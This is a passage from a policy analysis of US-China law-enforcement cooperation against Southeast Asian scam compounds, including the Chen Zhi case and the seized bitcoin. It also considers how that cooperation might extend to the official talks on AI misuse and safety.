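
Cambodia has some of the conditions Dubai had. It has one government with a national police force, and both Washington and Beijing want it to act. Its scam gangs are also splitting into smaller groups in flats and hotels, which resemble the Dubai sites more than walled compounds do. But a building that police raid in Cambodia may belong to a senator, and corrupt officials can warn the gang in advance. If the FBI and the MPS both knew the time of a raid and it leaked, neither could easily tell whether the leak had come from Cambodia or from the other agency.

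A joint raid in Cambodia could also lead to a dispute over who gets the suspects. Many bosses there are Chinese, and some have defrauded people in both China and the United States. Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China although American prosecutors had charged him first, and the same could happen after a joint raid. The two countries would need to agree beforehand that whichever received a suspect would let the other question him and copy his phones. Britain and the United States have already agreed to discuss which country should bring each case. The FBI and the MPS have announced no such rule.

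In Myanmar, the main difficulty is finding a host government, because militias control much of the land around the compounds. The Tai Chang compound, for instance, is in territory held by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group under US sanctions. China can deal with Myanmar's generals and some of the armed groups, but the FBI has mostly worked from outside the country. According to Fox News, the FBI seized $30 million connected with Tai Chang and other compounds and gave Starlink location data that led the company to suspend more than 7,000 terminals in Myanmar. Thai police and the FBI also arrested two people in Thailand in a case against the Shunda compound.

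Thailand may therefore be the closest equivalent to Dubai in the region. Its police made the only arrest outside the UAE in the Dubai case, and it has worked with both Chinese forces and the FBI against compounds across the border. A joint team there could arrest recruiters, launderers and managers as they passed through, but it could not raid the compounds without the consent of whoever controls the territory.

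Andrew Bailey of the FBI said in Bangkok that the gangs exploit weak governance and corruption and move people and money across Thailand, Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, according to China National News. After the Dubai raids, Semafor cited experts who did not expect the scams to decline much, for similar reasons.

### Whether the raids cut losses

The raids were too small to make a visible difference to national losses. If the nine sites took in $54 million a year, all of it from Americans, that is 0.75% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. The real share is smaller, because the gangs also defrauded people in other countries and many American victims never report their losses.

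Warnings to victims have probably saved more money than the joint operation, and they need no help from China. By April 2026 the FBI's Operation Level Up had reached almost 9,000 people and, by the bureau's estimate, saved them $562 million since it began in January 2024. That is about $240 million a year, more than four times the yearly takings of the nine sites. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have paid, but even if the true savings were half as large, they would still exceed the sites' takings.

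New offices are cheap. Equipping replacements for all 275 people arrested in Dubai would cost about $73,000, or half a day's takings, at the start-up cost that Ngo Minh Hieu gave for Vietnam. Dubai is more expensive than Vietnam, but a gang that lost its offices there could open new ones elsewhere.

Managers are harder to replace than phones and desks, so the lasting effect of the raids depends mostly on whom the police caught. When prosecutors announced the case, three of the six people charged in San Diego were in custody in Dubai, one was in custody in Thailand, and two were still free. Prosecutors did not say what would happen to the other 272 people arrested in Dubai.

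## How cooperation has broken down before

American and Chinese police had promised each other steady cooperation several times before Patel's working groups. In August 2022, Beijing suspended most of that cooperation within days of a dispute over Taiwan. Supporters of a partnership on fraud hope to keep such disputes from disrupting police work, and the record on drugs, hacking and fugitives is the best guide to whether they can.

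### Fentanyl

Until 2019 Chinese law restricted fentanyl one version at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result legally. In December 2018 Xi Jinping promised President Trump that China would control the whole class of drugs, and China kept the promise with rules that took effect on 1 May 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States almost stopped. But production shifted to Mexico, where drug gangs bought the ingredients from Chinese suppliers and made the drug themselves. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, still rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021.

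The two countries' first joint fentanyl prosecution took place in the same period. In 2017 American investigators gave Chinese police a lead about an online seller. Police in Hebei, the province around Beijing, broke up the ring and seized 11.9 kilograms of fentanyl, and in November 2019 a court there convicted nine people. Chinese police also gave American investigators the details of more than 50 people in the United States who had tried to buy from the ring, which led to more than 25 American investigations. The case went ahead during a trade war, so a bad relationship does not always stop investigators from working together.

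The next disputes did more harm to cooperation. In May 2020 Washington put the forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing complained that the listing obstructed work on fentanyl. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022, and on 5 August China suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. It also suspended climate talks and cancelled three sets of military talks.

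The channels reopened at different speeds. Presidents Biden and Xi revived the climate talks in November 2022, after about three months. Cooperation on drugs resumed after 15 months, when they met in California in November 2023, and the new working group on drugs first met on 30 January 2024. The day after the California meeting, Washington took the forensic institute off its blacklist. Beijing had lost little by waiting, because fentanyl was killing Americans rather than Chinese people, and it gained the institute's removal from the blacklist by resuming cooperation.

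The break probably contributed to a delay in China's controls on fentanyl ingredients. In March 2022 the UN's drug commission voted to put three of them under international control, and governments were supposed to apply the controls from that November. China did so in September 2024, almost two years late and a few months after the working group started. No one can show that Beijing would have acted on time without the quarrel, but American officials had no regular meeting during the break where they could raise the issue.

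President Trump then tried to pressure China with tariffs, which reached 20% on Chinese goods in February and March 2025, saying Beijing was not stopping the fentanyl trade. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, he cut the rate to 10%, and China began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. Raids on Chinese drug companies followed in 2026, with nine arrests and two plants closed.

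In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down these tariffs, ruling that the emergency law Trump had used did not allow them. Cooperation continued, with the raids in Dubai in April and Patel's visit to Beijing in July. This is mild evidence that the bargain did not depend on those tariffs, although Trump quickly turned to other tariff laws, so Beijing still had reason to fear new tariffs.

Overdose deaths are a poor measure of whether these deals worked. They rose after China tightened its rules in 2019 and began to fall in mid-2023, while cooperation was still suspended. The numbers of leads answered and suppliers prosecuted would be better measures, but neither government publishes them.

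### The hacking agreement of 2015

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies to steal trade secrets. By summer 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions over such thefts. On 25 September, during a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online, or knowingly support their theft, to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The two governments also set up a hotline and regular meetings on cybercrime.

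The American security company FireEye found that Chinese groups were breaking into more than 60 networks a month in early 2013, and fewer than 10 by May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two countries agreed in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. It may have been started by the American charges against Chinese army officers in May 2014, by Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption in the army, where some hackers sold their services on the side, or by both. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it noticed, and the remaining groups were becoming harder to detect.

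The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to support hacking for commercial gain had no mechanism for deciding whether a particular break-in violated it. Less than a month after the two presidents announced it, the security company CrowdStrike reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies. A hacker who copies a drug maker's files might be working for a Chinese competitor or for an intelligence officer interested in the company's customers, and the stolen files would be the same in either case.

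The two governments held three of the regular meetings under Obama. A replacement dialogue under Trump met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, to steal data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. By then senior American officials were saying publicly that China had broken the agreement. The agreement worked for two or three years at most, and neither government formally ended it.

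Fraud should be easier to check than hacking, because a pig-butchering gang's work has no legal purpose and American police can recognize a fake trading site as a crime without having to judge anyone's intentions. But the hackers also worked for the state that had promised to stop them, and police who take bribes from fraud gangs would have a similar conflict of interest.

### Fugitives

The United States and China have no extradition treaty. American courts and lawmakers distrust Chinese trials, where nearly every defendant is convicted and some face execution. China's extradition law forbids sending its citizens abroad for trial, so a treaty would bring few Chinese scam bosses to the United States unless Beijing changed that law.

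The United States and China have had a legal assistance agreement in force since 2001. It lets each ask the other for documents, witness statements and help seizing criminal money. It does not cover extradition, and either side may refuse a request if it thinks the request would harm its security or concerns a political offence.

An early attempt to share a witness damaged police cooperation between the United States and China for years. In 1988 police in both countries caught smugglers who had hidden heroin inside dead goldfish sent from Shanghai to San Francisco. Chinese police later flew one of the suspects, Wang Zongxiao, to California to testify. In court he said that they had tortured him into giving his account, and he asked for asylum. American judges refused to let the government return him. Chinese police had reason to feel cheated, but the judges could not have sent a man back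 to be tortured. The two police forces had not agreed on what would happen if the witness refused to go home.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, but it can deport people who have broken its immigration laws. In September 2015, a week before Xi's state visit, it sent back Yang Jinjun, a businessman on China's list of its 100 most wanted economic fugitives. The timing suggests that the return was partly a diplomatic gesture.

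Beijing also went after fugitives in the United States without American permission. In 2014 the MPS began Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring back people accused of corruption, some of whom had fled to the United States. American prosecutors say that its agents stalked a former Chinese official living in New Jersey and flew his elderly father over from China to press him to return. The agents left a note at his house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In June 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the scheme, including a retired New York police sergeant.

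Two months before that verdict, prosecutors had charged two men with running a secret police station for the MPS in Manhattan's Chinatown, and 34 of the ministry's officers with harassing Chinese dissidents online. The officers are presumably in China, where American police can't arrest them. The FBI's partner in the fraud working group is therefore a ministry whose officers American prosecutors accuse of crimes on American soil. An agreement on fugitives can reduce such conduct only if it gives Chinese police a lawful way to get back real criminals and American courts keep the power to refuse to hand over political opponents.

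### Which arrangements lasted

| Arrangement | What interrupted it | How long the break lasted |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2019 controls on fentanyl | Nothing | No break |
| Police cooperation on drugs | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 15 months to the agreement to restart, almost 18 to the first working group meeting |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Nearly two years to the first large deportation flight, in June 2024 |
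| 2015 hacking agreement | Renewed intrusions, with no announcement | The regular meetings lapsed after October 2017 |

China's controls on fentanyl survived because they were part of its own law. Repealing them to annoy Washington would have publicly embarrassed Beijing and helped drug dealers. Meetings are much easier to give up, because a government can cancel them quickly and later win concessions for restoring them, as Beijing did in 2023. The hacking agreement gradually broke down without either side cancelling it, because neither could check whether the other was keeping its promise.

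The 2022 suspension covered only dealings between the two governments. China remained a member of Interpol and attended that year's UN climate conference. A system for freezing stolen payments would therefore be less vulnerable to the next dispute if it ran through Interpol, or through rules that each country imposes on its own banks, than if it depended on monthly visits.

Cooperation on fraud might also survive political shocks better than cooperation on fentanyl, because fraud has victims in both countries. Morrison points out that most of fentanyl's victims have been Americans, while the scam centres had mainly trafficked and robbed Asians. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sees more similarity, writing in its March 2026 report that Beijing enforces the law selectively in both cases, when this serves its own interests. That view overlooks China's 2019 fentanyl controls,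 which mostly protected Americans. But the two cases will become more alike if fraud against Chinese people keeps falling, because Beijing would then lose less by suspending cooperation.

### Chen Zhi and the Prince Group

The Chen Zhi case tested cooperation because the United States and China wanted the same criminal. Chen was born in Fujian, China, moved to Cambodia in 2011 to sell property and became a Cambodian citizen three years later. His Prince Group grew into a conglomerate with a bank, hotels and housing developments. He became an adviser to Hun Sen, then prime minister, and later to Hun Sen's son and successor, Hun Manet.

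On 14 October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, and American prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), charges Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and to launder money. It alleges that Prince Group built and ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia, where captive workers carried out pig-butchering scams. Chen allegedly kept records of two "phone farms" where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. In 2022 one of his associates boasted that the group had been making more than $30 million a day in 2018 from fraud and related crimes. That would be about $11 billion a year, more than the Treasury estimates Americans lost to all Southeast Asian scam operations in 2024, so the boast may be inflated.

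One ledger lists the fraud each team ran at a compound called Jinhong Park. Five of the 16 entries concern Chinese victims, four European and American, four Vietnamese, two Taiwanese and one Russian. If the ledger is genuine, the United States and China both had a good claim to try Chen, and each had evidence that the other needed.

Chinese police started first, in 2020, when the Beijing police set up a special team to investigate Prince Group's online casinos, which took bets from people in China, where gambling is illegal. In 2022 a Chinese court put Prince Group's illegal gambling income at more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million). Chinese courts convicted several employees and associates, but neither Chen nor his senior managers appeared in the judgment.

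One explanation, according to American prosecutors, is that Prince Group bribed MPS and MSS officers for protection and warnings of raids. In May 2023 an MPS official allegedly told one of Chen's associates that he could get people from the group "off the hook", and the associate offered to "take care of" the official's son. Two months later the same associate allegedly told a Chinese police officer to have local police rob businesses and then sell them protection in the company's name. Chen also boasted of an arrangement to pay the MSS for warnings.

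Chen denies all the charges. The messages with named roles and dates are stronger evidence than the boasts, since a gang boss has reason to exaggerate his connections to officials. Even the messages show only corruption by particular officers, not a decision by the Chinese government to protect the group. Chen's custody matters so much because he may be the best witness against officers of the ministry that now holds him.

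### How China got the man

Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but none with the United States. After the indictment, Cambodia's interior ministry said it would cooperate if it received a formal request with enough evidence, and that it had not accused Chen of anything. In December 2025 a royal decree revoked his Cambodian citizenship. Police arrested him on 6 January 2026, and he was on his way to China within a day.

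Chen's nationality had been in dispute from the start. The indictment lists him as a citizen of five countries, including China and Cambodia. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, describes him as a Cambodian national, with a note that the department had corrected this detail. China does not recognise dual citizenship, so under Chinese law Chen probably lost his Chinese citizenship when he became Cambodian. But once Cambodia disowned him, China was the obvious place to send him, and if Beijing treats him as Chinese, its law forbids extraditing him to the United States.

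Two more suspects followed. Li Xiong, whom the Chinese authorities describe as a key member of the group, arrived in China on 1 April. Liu Ren arrived in June. Mainland police say Liu had founded a group that ran gambling platforms and aggressively recruited Chinese customers, Zhang (2026) reports in *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*.

Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026), citing the business magazine Caixin, reports that prosecutors dropped an accusation of concealing the proceeds of crime and added copyright infringement and intentional injury. Injury that causes death, or severe injury inflicted by especially cruel means, can carry the death penalty in China. The dropped accusation resembles the American charge of money laundering, but dropping it may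 be a technicality, because Chinese prosecutors usually use that offence against people who hide the proceeds of someone else's crime.

American federal courts do not try defendants who have never appeared before them, so the criminal case in Brooklyn has stopped. If China executes Chen, the case will end and no one will be able to question him about the bribes. There is also no sign that either country has given the other its evidence, although the United States has the ledgers and messages and China has custody of the people who wrote some of them.

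### How the United States got the money

On the day it announced the charges, the Justice Department also sued to keep about 127,271 bitcoin that it already held, then worth around $15 billion. A court can order this kind of forfeiture, in which the owner loses property tied to a crime, without convicting anyone, so the suit is continuing while Chen is in custody in China. Prosecutors sue the property itself and must show that it more likely than not came from crime.

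Prosecutors say that Chen laundered his profits through LuBian, a bitcoin mining business with computers in China and Iran. In December 2020 someone moved $3.5 billion worth of bitcoin out of LuBian's wallets. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, but the public did not learn of it for years. The coins did not move again until June 2024, when they went to new wallets. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that no one outside the American government knew who owned those wallets until October 2025, and that prosecutors still refuse to explain how the government got the coins.

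In November 2025 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state cybersecurity agency, accused the United States of the original bitcoin theft. The agency called it a likely "state-level hacker operation" and argued that an ordinary criminal would not have left the coins untouched for so long, according to Insurance Journal's *China Accuses US of Orchestrating $13 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025). In February 2026 the agency accused Washington more broadly of hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

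This argument is weak. Security researchers think LuBian generated its secret keys from a random number of only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer testing a million a second would try them all in 72 minutes, so the thief did not need a state's resources. A criminal may also leave coins alone because everyone can watch them move, and selling so many would attract attention. The American government could have taken them from such a thief in 2024 without having hacked anyone in 2020.

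But Washington has done little to rule out the Chinese claim that Americans stole the coins. Analysts have suggested several other explanations, including theft by an insider and a friendly hacker who gave the coins to the authorities. The Justice Department says only that it took legitimate action against Chen. James McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg that secrecy makes sense because revealing the methods could spoil future investigations. But the secrecy also leaves Chinese officials free to tell their public that the Americans robbed a man and then charged him with a crime to keep the money.

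### Who will get the bitcoin

Chen is one of dozens of parties who have asked the Brooklyn court for the coins. On 10 March 2026 his lawyers asked Judge Rachel Kovner to dismiss the suit or make the government explain how it got the coins. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to intervene. In June they asked the judge to order Chen and Prince Group to answer written questions, according to MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026). Such questions usually ask how a claimant came to own the property. Chen may supply evidence for his trial in China if he answers fully, but the judge can reject his claim if he doesn't.

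His arrest by China may have helped him in one respect. American law lets a judge reject a claim from a person who stays abroad to avoid prosecution, but not if the person is in custody in another country for crimes committed there.

People with court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism also want the coins, arguing that LuBian produced them in Iran with the government's backing. In March a judge allowed hundreds of people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue the coins, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin* (2025). Prosecutors say the coins have almost no connection with Iran.

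The compounds' victims are in a weaker position than any of these claimants. Most cannot identify particular coins as theirs, because launderers had mixed the money long before. They will probably have to wait until the government wins and then ask the Justice Department for a share, which it can grant or refuse. An order Trump signed in March 2025 directs the government to keep forfeited bitcoin in a national reserve instead of selling it, but allows it to return coins to victims. *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that lawyers are working out how to recover their clients' money, and that many victims who had gone to the police never got an answer.

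The seized bitcoin would be enough to repay the American victims whom investigators have already identified. A New York network that helped scammers at one Prince Group compound took $18 million from 259 people, or 0.2% of what the coins were worth in March 2026. But prosecutors put worldwide losses in the billions, and the fund shrinks whenever the price of bitcoin drops. By March the coins had lost about $6 billion in value since the announcement, which would bring the $17 billion that Patel says the FBI seized in its whole campaign closer to $11 billion.

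| What both countries want | Who has it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and two associates | China | Chen formally arrested in July 2026; no trial announced |
| About 127,271 bitcoin | United States | Dozens of rival claims before a Brooklyn judge |
| Ledgers, messages and payment records | United States | Partly public in the indictment |
| Other assets | Hong Kong, Britain, Singapore and Taiwan, among others | Hong Kong's High Court froze about HK$8.9 billion ($1.1 billion) in May 2026 |

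A case in Britain has the same problem in reverse. British police hold about 61,000 bitcoin bought with money that a Chinese businesswoman, Qian Zhimin, had stolen from some 128,000 investors in China. Britain convicted her, so it has both the criminal and the money, while the victims are in China. In this case Beijing has gone to court, and in September 2026 judges in Tianjin accepted a petition from prosecutors to confiscate the coins. Investors have six months to join the proceedings, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026). On 12 October the High Court in London decided that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, though not yet who owns the coins.

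In the Prince Group case, Beijing has so far argued through its cybersecurity agency, and no one has reported Chinese prosecutors asking the Brooklyn court for anything. The American case includes losses to Chinese victims, since the Jinhong Park ledger lists them beside the others. Under the 2001 legal assistance agreement, the FBI could ask to question Chen by video before his trial, and Chinese prosecutors could send Brooklyn a list of his victims in China. Either request would take a few pages, and the side that made it would learn a good deal from a refusal.

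## Whether cooperation on fraud can carry over to AI risks

If Chinese prosecutors let the FBI question Chen Zhi, police cooperation would pass a hard test, but AI also raises problems that police cannot solve. Some AI risks resemble fraud because private criminals cause them. Others come from the powerful systems that American and Chinese companies are racing to build, and each government regards the other's projects as part of the danger. The two governments discuss AI in separate talks, and the public agenda for those talks does not include fraud.

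### The AI dialogue since May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in May 2024, had achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning terrorists, criminals and other private groups. According to aisafetychina, the Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda, and Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. The first meeting came after about 18 weeks. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to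 discuss trade and AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it had taken place within the regular trade consultations.

Xi visited Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue among the results, along with another exchange due in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A separate item praises joint police work against drugs, but none of the eight mentions fraud. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

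Bessent's agenda for the November talks was for the two sides to share methods for testing models and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning.

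The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi called cooperation on drugs, deportations and telecom fraud highly effective, then spoke separately about preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control. Fortune (2025) reports that he also named fraud and AI as separate subjects when he met Trump in October 2025. Beijing seems to regard fraud as a policing matter, even when the scammers use AI.

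AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen, an agreement that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the summit, still described the November exchange as planned. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

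### Proposals for joint work on misuse

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants from both sides. In the first essay, Kyle Chan makes three proposals.

The governments could agree on common guidelines for what AI models must refuse to do, above all in cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Otherwise criminals can look for the least restrictive model in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also share information about people who try to misuse AI, including sample prompts, patterns in their behaviour and their likely aims. Finally, they could open emergency channels for cases such as Chan's example of an attack on one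 country disguised to look as if it came from the other, where a quick call might prevent retaliation.

Fraud fits the second proposal best. Refusal rules for biological weapons would not stop a model from writing messages for a romance scam, and such scams seldom bring two governments close to a crisis.

Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, wants cooperation to proceed in small, separable steps. These might begin with similar safeguards in both countries against chemical and biological misuse, limited exchanges between regulators, and joint exercises with simulated emergencies. Qi expects this to build trust, because each step lets the two sides test their assumptions without exposing much. Like Cai Cuihong's rule of bounded scope, this approach would let a project on fraud go ahead while the governments disagreed about chips. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, doubts that two countries are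 enough, since AI spreads far faster than nuclear technology did and criminals can use whichever country regulates it least.

Tsinghua's Xiao Qian comes closest to proposing fraud as a topic for the official talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls misuse by private groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lists AI-enabled fraud later, along with compatible systems for marking AI-generated content. She notes that Beijing has published no clear agenda, which leaves Washington to shape the discussion.

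Xiao thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, and she advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. But in November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The presidents met anyway, though the new limits may have made a technical session harder to arrange.

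In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping technical talks on AI separate from trade disputes. The talks would exclude export controls, China's access to American models and pressure on China to give up open-weight models. Each side would send technical experts as well as senior officials, and neither would make its own safety measures conditional on a concession from the other. The September meeting instead placed AI within the trade consultations, led by the officials who negotiate tariffs. The AI talks therefore have influential backers, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt them too.

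### The case for starting with extreme risks

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace would concentrate the official talks on the worst things AI could do. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting with ways to test models for extreme risks. For example, the two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. Singer opposes sharing the prompts that extract dangerous information and rejects any deal that gives China chips in return for safety promises.

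Singer thinks such a conversation has become possible because Chinese researchers now take the same dangers seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a founder of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Singer does not discuss fraud, but an agenda this narrow leaves little room for it.

In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 specialists to rate 12 possible subjects for the talks on feasibility and importance. Seven were former US officials who had dealt with China, and six came from AI safety work or unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, risks from non-state actors ranked near the top, along with biological and other weapons.

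All 13 respondents came from Kimmel's professional contacts or their referrals, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion in general and does not measure the views of Chinese officials. Still, the former officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they had attended earlier talks.

Singer's argument is strong for the AI dialogue, which meets rarely and has few specialists. But it does not justify neglecting fraud, because the FBI and the MPS already have a working group for it. The group could invite technical experts when a case involves AI, which would leave Bessent and He free to discuss more dangerous systems.

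### What sharing data would involve

An invented case shows how the data would pass from one holder to another. A gang in Cambodia uses an American chatbot to court a nurse in Ohio and a shopkeeper in Chengdu. The AI company notices one account writing love messages for 40 characters. It has the account's email address, phone number, internet addresses and payment details. One message contains a cryptocurrency wallet address, which investigators can trace to an exchange that may have a record of who withdrew the money. Chinese police may have a phone from a raid that contains the gang's messages with the shopkeeper.

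| Kind of data | Who mostly holds it | What a partner could do with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | AI companies, messaging services, social networks | Find the gang's other accounts | May identify innocent users |
| Payment traces | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, stablecoin issuers; wallet transfers are often public | Freeze money and find the person who cashes out | Bank secrecy, and speed |
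| Conversation patterns | AI companies, victims, police with seized phones | Teach software to recognise the same script | Gangs change a script once they know police have it |
| Full conversations | The same | Prove a case in court | Expose victims' private lives |

Governments have little of this information until a victim complains, a company volunteers it or a court orders its release. Companies already cooperate with one another; for example, a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the Poipet network. Companies would be much warier of cooperating with a Chinese ministry. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Xiao reports that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in it.

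American law also makes it harder to share data with China. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents, except in emergencies and some other cases. Lawyers have not settled how far it covers chatbot conversations. Chinese police who wanted such messages would normally have to request them under the legal assistance agreement of 2001, and an American judge would have to approve a warrant. This process can take months. A Justice Department rule from 2025 also restricts bulk commercial transfers of Americans' personal data to China, although it exempts official government business.

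China has a similar barrier. Its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, forbid organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign police without official approval. A Chinese AI company that found a scammer targeting Americans would need that approval before sending the FBI any data it stored in China about the scammer.

The two countries also think differently about privacy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from both countries. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, where it rated agreement weak. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order on AI that supplied much of the American material.

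Privacy matters here because software for spotting scammers makes mistakes. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are scammers, and its software catches 90% of the scammers from the pattern of their conversations but also wrongly flags one ordinary user in a thousand. It would flag 9,000 scammers and about 100,000 innocent people, such as novelists and people who want help with a love letter. Only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to a scammer. No company should send that list to any police force, least of all China's, since American prosecutors have charged some of its officers with harassing dissidents.

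A second check could remove most of the innocent users. Suppose the company keeps only those accounts that also match a phone number or wallet from a victim's complaint, and that 70% of the flagged scammers match but only one in a thousand of the flagged innocent users does. That leaves 6,300 scammers and about 100 innocent people. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that sharing should start with wallets and scripts, without names. Police could later ask for account details about particular suspects.

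### Rules for AI companies

Chinese rules make more information available to the police. Regulations from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to act when users break the law, keep records and report the cases to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number.

China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. The MPS was one of the four agencies that issued them. AI services must put visible or audible labels on much of what they generate and hide a second label in the file's metadata. Online platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find signs that content is AI-generated. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

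These rules would catch a careless scammer who posts an AI-generated portrait on a Chinese social network. They do much less about a love message, because the file's metadata is lost when the text is copied into a chat. Taking a screenshot of a picture also loses its metadata. The rules cover services for the public in China, so they don't apply to a compound in Myanmar that uses an American chatbot. Scam managers' fear of Chinese models may show that China's supervision deters them, but it has also led them to use American models.

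American rules mostly deal with what people do with AI. Siddiqui and colleagues cite Giardini and Fritz, who contrasted American prohibitions with China's licensing of certain AI systems. Wire fraud is a crime whether or not a machine writes the message, and telephone regulators have applied the restrictions on robocalls to AI-generated voices since 2024. But no federal law makes a chatbot company verify its users' identities or report scammers. Companies close accounts under their own terms of service. A 2024 California law requires large providers to put hidden markers in images, video and audio, but not in text.

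The two countries could make their hidden markers in AI-generated content readable by each other's software, as Xiao suggests, without adopting each other's rules. A dating app in the United States could then warn a user that a portrait came from a Chinese image generator. This would be cheap and would not require names or private messages. It would mainly help against gangs that don't bother to remove the markers.

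### Moving to another model

The behaviour of current models already gives some support to Chan's idea of safety arbitrage. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (May 2026) cited an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Someone who wanted such help would have a reason to switch to Kimi, and a common standard would partly remove that reason.

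AI models seldom refuse romance scammers' requests, so the scammers usually switch companies because their accounts have been closed. A banned gang can register again with a new phone number or move to a competitor, and the Telegram bot that Anthropic found offered several companies' models in one place. Shared refusal rules would do little to stop such gangs. Companies would hinder them more by sharing the gangs' phone numbers and payment details, so that several accounts closed in the same week.

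A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no account for a company to close. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe keeping safeguards in such models as an unsolved technical problem. Running a Chinese open-weight model this way would also remove scam managers' worry about surveillance, because their prompts would not have to leave their own machines.

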